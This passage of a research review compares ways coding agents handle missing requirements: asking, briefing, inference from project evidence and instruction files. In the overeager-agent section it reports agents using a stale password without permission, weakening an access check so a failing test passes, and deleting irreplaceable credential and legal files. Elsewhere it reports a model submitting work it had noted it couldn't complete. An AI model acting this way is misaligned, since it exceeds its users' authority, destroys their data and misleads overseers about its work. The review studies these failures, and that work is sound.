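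The annotators placed the gaps where only exploration would reveal them, so the result doesn't show how common hidden gaps are in ordinary work. It also doesn't show that an agent has to start building before it can ask. Much of the missing information was in the data, which an agent can look at in plan mode. An agent planning the sales export would probably find the refunds table this way. But it might not learn that the oldest orders have no region recorded until it ran the finished query and got a row with no region name.

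### How well agents ask

Trinh and colleagues ran four models under a full-information condition, in which the agent got every missing detail in writing at the start. They ran the same models again with those details left out and the question tool available. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when left to ask | Gaps the agent asked about | Questions that were relevant |
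|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
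| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures in places. These come from its main table of results.)

The drop is very large, partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the information. They also rejected missing details that an experienced developer could fill in with a common default, such as retrying three times. The table therefore shows how agents perform when they have to ask, but not how often they have to ask in real work.

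The scoring is also strict, because an agent fails the task if it misses a single gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only about 14% of attempts. A user might be fairly pleased with an agent that asked about three of the four, depending on what it got wrong on the last one.

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so the researchers also calculated a score called Ask-F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where R is the share of gaps found and P is the share of questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking fifty questions has R = 0.8 and P = 0.08, and scores 14.5%. A model can evidently be good at asking in one kind of work and not in another, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models on the database tasks, 57.5%, and the worst on the programming tasks, 29.9%.

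The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column that was documented as missing from the live database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't complete the task and then submitted an answer anyway, so a better way of noticing gaps wouldn't have helped in those cases.

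Newer models do better. In the researchers' fuller results, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the programming tasks, and its questions covered 55% of the gaps. None of the four models in the table passed even 10% of those tasks. With the invented costs above, GPT-5.5's coverage would make asking cheaper than briefing if we ignore the time spent answering irrelevant questions, which made up 57% of the questions it asked on those tasks.

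Training can probably improve agents' questions further. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Both its questions and its pass rate improved on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases.

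### Asking helps when the agent does it

Two experiments with an easier set-up had more favourable results. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and had a language model shorten each one until a coding agent should no longer be able to solve it. They ran six models with the full text, with only the short version, and with the short version plus a simulated user who knew the full text. In the last condition, the instructions required the agent to ask questions.

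Asking improved the results of all six models, by up to 74% over the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Every model still did significantly worse than with the full text.

When asking was optional, most of the models couldn't reliably tell an incomplete task from a complete one. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete tasks when the instructions merely allowed questions about anything unclear. When the instructions stressed how much success depended on asking, that fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete tasks. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. The researchers looked for questions only in the first three turns, so this part of the study can't show whether an agent would have noticed a gap later.

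Agents that looked at the code first asked the most useful questions. The Claude Sonnet models asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the software should behave, which users tend to know. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that the simulated user couldn't supply or that the agent could have found in the code. A real user who doesn't program would also struggle to answer questions about details such as database indexes.

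*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested a way to make asking more reliable on an underspecified version of the same benchmark, using separate agents to detect missing information and write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a third-party summary, the same model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with the full text. Asking through separate agents therefore made up nearly all of that difference.

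According to the summary, the divided system asked about 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, whereas a simpler interactive baseline asked almost all of its questions early. This fits the idea that useful questions come up during the work, but the extra agent may also have helped in other ways. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also reached 69.4% in the divided system, but it asked the user more questions, an average of 8.7 on the tasks where it asked any, compared with 3.1 for Claude.

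Several differences may explain why asking nearly closed the gap here and barely helped in HiL-Bench. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues planted separate gaps and let each question resolve at most one. Here, a simulated user with a full bug report can answer one good question with several missing facts. The tasks here were also much easier to solve without help, as the 54.8% shows. The code may have contained the answer in some cases, and the model may have remembered the solution in others. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems.

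### Why agents miss gaps

Having a model attempt a request several times and comparing the results can fail to reveal that the request is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models frequently settled on the same wrong interpretation in every attempt. For example, if a model always reads "quarterly" as calendar quarters, the accountants will reject the sales export even if ten attempts at it agree.

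Another approach is to produce many possible questions and discard those whose answers wouldn't change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) does this, and reports that it found more of the necessary questions than the harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands with the same model. The improvement came from the software around the model, so a low score for a model on its own may understate what a well-designed product can do.

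The cost model implies that agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. It varied how clear the request was, how clearly the request identified the target of the action, and how much harm a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while cues about possible harm had only a weak effect. An agent may therefore guess about a live server much as it would about a file name, which is a reason for the briefing to cover points where a mistake would be dangerous, even if the agent can ask.

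### What a late answer is worth

Even a good question may come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They start from this bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI, the value of information, is used here to mean how much the information raises the chance of success. VOI(0) is its value at the start, and VOI(t) is its value at a later moment t. C(t), which the researchers call commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, and 1 − C(t) is the part of the work that the answer can still improve. If the information would have added 40 percentage points at the start and C has reached 0.5, it can now add at most 20. The researchers expected C to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because nearly every step depends on the goal, and more slowly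 when only a data source is missing.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. That holds for sending an email, but a coding agent can rewrite a file. Another problem is that C is defined as a share of the run so far. If the agent's first action depends on the goal, C is already 100%, and the formula treats a correction after that action as worthless. Defining C as a share of the whole run would avoid this. The researchers didn't measure C, so their experiments test the general expectation more than the formula.

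The experiment used 84 tasks from the collection of Pu and colleagues, each with some information removed. Partway through a run, a message supplied the missing information, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of an answer's timing separately from the agents' skill at asking for it.

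The table gives success rates for tasks with a missing goal, counting a task as passed if one of three attempts passed. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks in which the agent calls various tools.

| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
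| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped a great deal early in the run and not at all late in it. The benefit of receiving missing inputs declined more gradually with delay. The success rate was 0.46 when the information came after 10% of the run, 0.36 when it came after 50%, and 0.33 when it never came.

The claims in the paper's abstract go further than these figures. According to the abstract, information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, but on MCP-Atlas about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30%, and success fell to the level of no information only at 70%. The abstract also states that any kind of information is worse than none if it arrives after the midpoint. On MCP-Atlas, however, the score was 0.39 with late information about the goal and 0.40 with none, and on SWE-Bench Pro all four kinds of information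 still helped at 90%. The abstract presents the findings as a correction to the belief that earlier is always better, yet the results section concludes that "Earlier is always better".

The samples are also small. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from 18 combinations of task and model. Of these, 14 passed when the information came at 10%, then 9, 8 and 7 as it came later, so the difference between 50% and 70% is a single pass. The figures for missing context on MCP-Atlas come from five combinations. A third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, showed no clear effect of timing for goals, but its tasks were so hard that agents passed only 20% of them even when they knew the goal from the start.

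Late answers were more useful in the programming tasks. A goal supplied at 90% of the run still gave about two thirds of the benefit of knowing it from the start, perhaps because code is easy to change. This result also needs some caution, because a few of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment and the timing could make no difference. Late answers also wasted effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of actions with no counterpart in a fully informed run rose from 0.7 when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%.

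In a separate set of 300 runs on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let the agents ask questions and told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its runs, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas curve holds more generally, those questions came too late to help much with a missing goal. These rates may not carry over to everyday use, where users aren't scripted and can interrupt.

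Together with the exploration experiment, this leaves a fairly narrow period for good questions. An agent that asks before looking at the project misses most of the hidden gaps, and one that asks after building half the product may have to rebuild it. For the sales export, the best time to ask about refunds is just after the agent finds the table and before it writes the query.

### The reply from the briefing side

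Someone who favours briefing can cite the same experiments. In HiL-Bench, agents passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information in writing and 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced their agents to ask questions and gave them a cooperative user, all six models still did worse than they had with the full text. The best arrangement in *Ask or Assume?* approached the full-information result but did not match it. And if answers lose value with time, they are most useful before the work starts.

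Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up that ran five harnesses on the HiL-Bench tasks, argues that people will always know things that no document contains. Its examples include what the product is meant to do, how the business usually works, and "the one thing the PM [product manager] never wrote down". An advocate of briefing would reply that the PM could write that last item down before the task begins.

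This is good advice for anything the manager knows and can bring to mind. But the full-information condition makes briefing look more effective than it would be in practice, because it relies on hindsight. In HiL-Bench, the people who supplied the missing details had created the gaps themselves and had a complete list of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their agents the original report plus the developers' later discussion of it, so part of the "full" text came from people working on the problem. A sales manager writing a briefing in advance has neither a list of the gaps nor a record of later discussion.

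The experiments are also a poor test of the strongest argument for asking. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have one definite answer, which the simulated colleague had from the start. That covers a manager who forgot to mention the financial year, but not the refunds question if nobody at the company has decided it and the agent's question prompts the decision. To find out how common such cases are, researchers could have people write the best briefing they can, let agents work from it with permission to ask, and then check which of the agents' questions those people could have answered before the work began.

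## The case for letting the agent infer what the briefing leaves out

Sometimes the person who assigned a task doesn't know the answer to an agent's question, but the project's code or records contain it. Suppose the sales manager has never thought about refunds, but the company's annual report already subtracts each refund from the quarter of the original sale. The manager couldn't have put this rule in the briefing or given it in reply to a question, but an agent could find it by reading the code that produces the report.

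Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* that agents should routinely look for requirements in this way. They built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test whether agents can. Their main example is an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", which would make sense if a timeout meant the payment had failed. But the shop's request logs show that the payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, in which case a retry would charge the customer twice.

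Asking the owner might not help here. If the agent asks whether it should retry every payment that times out, the owner will probably say yes. To ask a more useful question, the agent would have to suspect that some of the payments had gone through, and by then it could check the logs itself.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues call the requirements in the owner's instruction the stated requirements. In the example, the only one is that the shop should try the payment again. The true requirements are everything the finished work must satisfy, whether or not the owner knows it. In the example, they include charging exactly once per order. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads files and runs tests.

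The difference between the stated and the true requirements is the specification gap. An agent is "outcome aligned" if it delivers work that meets every true requirement while the instruction still covers only some of them. The researchers write the outcome as a product:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

Here x is the finished project, and each r equals 1 if the project meets the corresponding requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A retry module that recovers from real failures but sometimes charges twice gets 1 × 0 = 0.

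The owner can also close the gap after delivery, by seeing the double charges and sending a new instruction. But then the owner learns of each missing requirement only after something has visibly gone wrong, in this case at a customer's expense.

This scheme assumes that the project determines the right answer, whatever the owner believes. That is reasonable for double charges, which almost every shop owner would reject. It doesn't work for the customer names in the sales export, because only a person can decide what to do with them.

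### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The research tasks include studies of devices, machine learning experiments and work on online systems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 made the tasks from fully specified ones. For each task, they invented an owner who understood only part of what the project needed and might be wrong about causes. They then removed the other requirements from the text and left evidence of them in the code, in records of past runs, or in tests that an agent could run. Human experts checked in every task that the evidence was enough to determine each requirement and that no file simply stated it.

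Agents attempted the tasks under three conditions:

- **Literal:** the agent gets the owner's incomplete instruction, and its system prompt tells it to treat this as the whole specification and add nothing.
- **Partial:** the agent gets the same incomplete instruction, but its system prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence that may be incomplete or mistaken. The prompt tells it to inspect the project and run experiments before delivering.
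- **Full:** the agent gets the same system prompt as in the partial condition, with an instruction that states all five requirements.

In the partial condition, the agent can also question the owner, played by the model GPT-5.6-Terra. The model answers only from what the invented owner would know. To any other question, it replies "I do not know" and asks the agent to find out from the project. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, the simulated colleague had every answer.

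The table gives the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, within four deliveries | Full, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
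| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

Without the full instruction, the success rate on the first delivery fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The test also included four smaller models, but they mostly failed even with full information, so their results provide little evidence about inference.

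The drop would be smaller if agents got credit for each requirement. Kimi-K3 met 68.8% of the individual requirements in the partial condition but met all five in only 21.9% of the tasks. The eight models lost 23 to 43 points when scored by requirement.

All eight models met more of the requirements on the first delivery when they were told to look for evidence than when they were told to work literally. The difference ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points. Some of it comes from how strict the literal condition was. Agents were told to leave unrelated defects alone even if fixing them would improve the project, and few people brief an agent that way.

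On the first delivery in the partial condition, the best model completed 40% of the software tasks, but no model completed more than 8.3% of the research tasks. Liu and colleagues think the research tasks were harder because a missed software requirement often produces a visible fault when the agent runs the program. A research project with the wrong control group runs without any error, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading the records.

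### What agents do with a complaint

After each failed delivery, the simulated owner saw one consequence of the failure and wrote a new instruction about it. The agent could deliver up to four times. Kimi-K3 recovered about 70% of its lost success rate this way and GPT-5.6-Sol about 35%. No model reached its full-information result, even with four attempts instead of one.

The improvement came mostly from the owner's complaints. Depending on the model, agents fixed 37% to 59% of the reported problems by the next delivery. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them.

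Across the eight models, 40% of the reported problems were still there two deliveries later. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction spelled them out, so they could usually write the code. They had trouble working out the general rule from one complaint. In one task, the owner reports that a program didn't return a network connection after a response ended. The general rule is that the program must close the connection whether the response finishes, fails, or is abandoned halfway. An agent that repairs only the reported case will probably write a test for that case too, and the test will pass.

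The models handled one task very differently. Marek, the owner, wants a nightly check that reports when servers no longer match their approved settings, but his instruction states only one of the five requirements. Given an instruction that stated all five, GPT-5.6-Luna met them all on its first delivery. Given Marek's, it met one at first, then three, four and finally five as complaints came in. Kimi-K3 found two of the unstated requirements in the records before its first delivery. GPT-5.6-Sol never got past two requirements. After its first repair, it checked the work against its own interpretation of the rules and delivered the same files twice more.

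### Planning first did not help

Much of the missing information is in the project, so it seems natural to have the agent investigate before it edits anything. Liu and colleagues tried this with three models, using a plan mode that also let the agent run experiments and ask the owner questions.

Plan mode didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi-K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. Those drops are only three tasks and two tasks, but the share of individual requirements met also fell, by 13.5 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's score had varied by only about one point when the researchers repeated the ordinary partial condition. According to the researchers, the agents often stopped exploring too soon, wrote a plan that covered part of the task, and then carried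 it out.

Nobody reviewed these plans. A colleague who knew the payment system might have spotted the rule missing from one of them, but the owner in these tasks would not have.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers also read 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, covering all twelve models, and gave each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own in place of one the project documents | 25% |
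| A test the agent ran showed the fault, but the agent never fixed it | 21% |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% |
| The agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24% |

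In 72 of the 100 cases, the agent mishandled evidence that the project contained. Telling agents to look harder would probably help with only some of these, because in 21 cases the fault appeared in the agent's own test output. The smaller models accounted for most of the breakdowns.

In the most common failure, the agent replaced a documented rule with one it had inferred and defended the result through several rounds of complaints. Inference in general carries this risk, and the owner may find such an agent harder to correct than one that simply followed the instruction.

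### How much agents could infer in real sessions

Liu and colleagues sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out an important requirement. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

The paper's abstract describes these requirements as inferable "from the project", but its appendix uses a broader test of whether the agent could have inferred the requirement from anything earlier in the session, including errors and the results of its own work. Some of the 52% may therefore have become apparent only after the agent had built something. The annotators also knew what the user eventually asked for, and a requirement looks more obvious once someone has stated it.

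The other 48% had to come from a person. The user might have put a requirement in a better briefing if they knew it at the start, or given it in answer to a question during the work if they hadn't thought of it yet. The annotation doesn't separate these cases, but it suggests that even an agent that inferred everything it could would need briefings and questions for about half of the later requirements.

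The benchmark can't provide such an estimate because its designers made sure the project contained evidence for every missing requirement. The benchmark's instructions are also far less complete than many real ones. They cover none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, whereas in 44 of the 100 real sessions the first instruction covered everything important. The drop of 53 to 67 points therefore doesn't predict how much a user loses by writing a short prompt.

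The findings are also limited by the use of simulated owners. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of the owners' messages five times each and found that 96% conveyed exactly what the owner had seen. But they acknowledge that real owners may express half of what they believe or reveal their wishes gradually. A real shop owner might also open the payment records when asked about timeouts.

### What developers tell their models to do

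OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither wants a model to follow instructions purely literally. Under OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, a model doing agentic work should fill in missing details "autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). That includes preferring reversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and avoiding bad surprises.

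OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To prevent this, the model should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a related rule: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This rule is a guideline, and OpenAI designs guidelines so that even an implied user preference can override them. An instruction file that tells the agent not to interrupt would presumably be enough to override this one.

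*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes helpfulness as help that reflects people's deeper interests and intentions, rather than "naive instruction-following". Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and compares this to trusting an experienced professional rather than giving them a checklist. It sees a stronger case for clear rules where mistakes would be severe enough that people need to predict what the model will do.

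Under either document, the agent in the payment example should read the logs and prevent double charges. Both also leave a lot to the agent's judgement, since "where appropriate" doesn't specify which gaps the agent should ask about.

OpenAI thinks that even a very capable model would still need detailed written rules. Intelligence can often replace rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it can't settle which trade-offs people want. The company adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, and that ambiguity does more damage as models become more capable and act more on their own. OpenAI is discussing the rules for a whole model, but its argument also applies to the sales export. A smarter agent would be better at finding the annual report's refund rule, but its intelligence wouldn't help it decide whether the company wants customer names in the file.

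### Inferring a requirement is not inferring permission

The main objection to this approach is that the agent might act on its conclusions without permission. Suppose the agent in the shop reads the logs and finds forty customers the shop has charged twice. It could reasonably infer that they are owed refunds. But the owner asked for a retry module, and nobody has authorised the agent to send refunds. The logs are good evidence of what the payment code must do, but not of whether the agent may move the shop's money.

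*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority on harmless requests. It counts an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads sensitive material such as stored passwords.

In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to deploy a service to staging, the copy of a system that a team uses for testing. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, searched the user's command history, found an old database password, wrote it into a settings file and completed the deployment. Like the agent Liu and colleagues want, it noticed an unstated requirement, found what it needed in the records and finished without bothering anyone, but it used the password without the user's permission.

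Another user reports that a test is failing with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the access check so that it let everyone through. In a third scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four harnesses in the researchers' example deleted that file.

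### Does it help to state the limits?

The 76-scenario pilot that Abdo and Brom cite in favour of scope statements comes from Qu and colleagues, who also ran it with two other models. Removing the statement had a similar effect on all three. GLM-4.6 went from 0% to 17.1%, MiniMax-M2.7 from 3.9% to 21.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The result was much less impressive in a larger set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers varied the wording of the request, the files, the distractions and the temptations as well as the statement of scope.

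| Where the task stated its limits | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| In a hint in the README file | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Explicitly | 11.8% | 10.1% |

The figures are the share of runs with an overeager action. They fall in the expected order, but the difference is only about three percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the larger effect as an upper bound for tasks that are sensitive to such statements. Results on that set were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 21.1% of runs with one random seed and 6.6% with another. The pilot result alone therefore probably overstates how much a statement of scope protects against overeager actions.

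The harness made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an overeager action in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Across the three models that ran in every harness, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less work.

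The researchers attribute this to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. But they had switched off its confirmation setting, as they had for Claude Code and Codex, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. With confirmations on, a user could have refused some of the actions in the other harnesses. The automatic scoring was also a little harsh. Two people reviewed 50 runs, and their verdict supported 19 of the 25 that the scoring had flagged as overeager.

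A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks across four harnesses and five models. In one example, four agents were asked to move data from an old database to a new one, and all four leaked the live system's passwords. *SNARE* builds its scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the 19.5% rate is not an estimate for ordinary work.

### Can an agent infer its limits too?

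Someone who favours inference could reply that these agents inferred too little. The project often contains evidence of what is off limits, and a careful agent would use it. In one scenario, a folder of old files contains a README marked "do not delete". OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted everything in the folder, including the README and a file that the company had to keep for legal reasons.

This works only where somebody has left such a sign. No file in the staging project forbids using old passwords from the command history, so an agent that treats whatever isn't forbidden as permitted will use them. An agent that wrongly infers a requirement usually adds a feature that someone can remove, but one that wrongly infers permission may destroy the only copy of something or send money to strangers.

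TiGanEval doesn't test for this. Its score counts only the five requirements, so unrequested changes that leave them intact don't lower the score. A model trained to do well on it could become better at finding requirements while also becoming more likely to exceed its authority.

An agent can act freely on inferred requirements when its changes are within the task and easy to undo, and ask before it spends money, deletes data or uses a password. In the shop example, it would build the check against double charges without asking. It would then give a list of the forty customers to the owner, who would handle the refunds.

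## Whether instruction files help agents complete tasks

An agent that has to work out a project's rules from its code and records will miss some, so it seems sensible to write them down in an instruction file. Researchers have tested whether these files help by giving agents the same tasks with and without one. The files made little measurable difference to how many tasks the agents completed, but nearly all of the tasks were already clear without them.

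### The ETH Zurich experiment

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares more tasks and agents than any other study. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, built a new benchmark, CtxBench, because the projects in older benchmarks had no instruction files. It has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. In each task, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature that the developers had already handled, and hidden tests check the result. The researchers also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without instruction files.

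The experiments covered four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file it had generated beforehand using its vendor's recommended setup prompt. On CtxBench, each agent also attempted each task with the developers' own file.

| Tasks | Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
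|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | – |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | – |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | – |
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | – |
| CtxBench | Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| CtxBench | GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| CtxBench | GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| CtxBench | Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

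The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. The generated files lowered it by about 2 points on CtxBench and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The p-value for the developers' files is 0.21, which means that files with no effect would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. For the generated files, the p-values are 0.37 and 0.87. Press reports often quote different figures, which come from an earlier version of the paper.

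The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038). The paper's 7% margin is the relative difference. This was the only significant result in four such comparisons, so the evidence is tentative.

Generated files probably did worse because they mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere in the project. The researchers checked this by deleting the projects' other documentation and rerunning all the agents except Claude Code, which they left out to save money. Generated files then improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A team with no documentation may therefore benefit from generating a file. Using a stronger model to write it didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for the two weaker models, performance rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CtxBench.

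### What agents did with the files

Logs of the agents' actions show that they used the files, so the small effect can't be explained by agents ignoring them. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

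The overviews were less useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and others encourage teams to describe the project's layout, and eight of the twelve developer-written files in CtxBench had a section for this. A useful overview should help the agent find the relevant code sooner, so Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first opened or changed a file that the developers had edited in their own solution. Neither kind of instruction file meaningfully reduced that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded it.

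Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files than without any. This extra work is usually good practice, but on these tasks it rarely turned a failure into a success.

### A smaller experiment with repeated runs

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, by the independent researcher Prakhar Khatri, tested newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. The agent got either no file, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a set of pages about the project that it could open during the task. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times in each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

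Claude passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the pages. Chance could easily account for these differences.

The experiment could still have missed a large effect. Khatri calculates that a true difference of 30 points would have shown up as significant only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Differences are hard to detect because an agent passes most tasks every time or fails them every time, whatever context it is given. On the four tasks chosen because Codex passed them only sometimes, it did somewhat better without any file (58%) than with either kind of context (42%).

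Khatri also looked at near misses, in which the agent's code failed at most four of the hidden tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case, the agent wrote a complete optimisation for a compiler but introduced a bug that no instruction file would have prevented.

Another case is less clear. The developers of a Google Firebase library wanted it to renew a login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice. But a sentence in the task description could have specified the behaviour the developers wanted, although a general instruction file would be unlikely to mention it.

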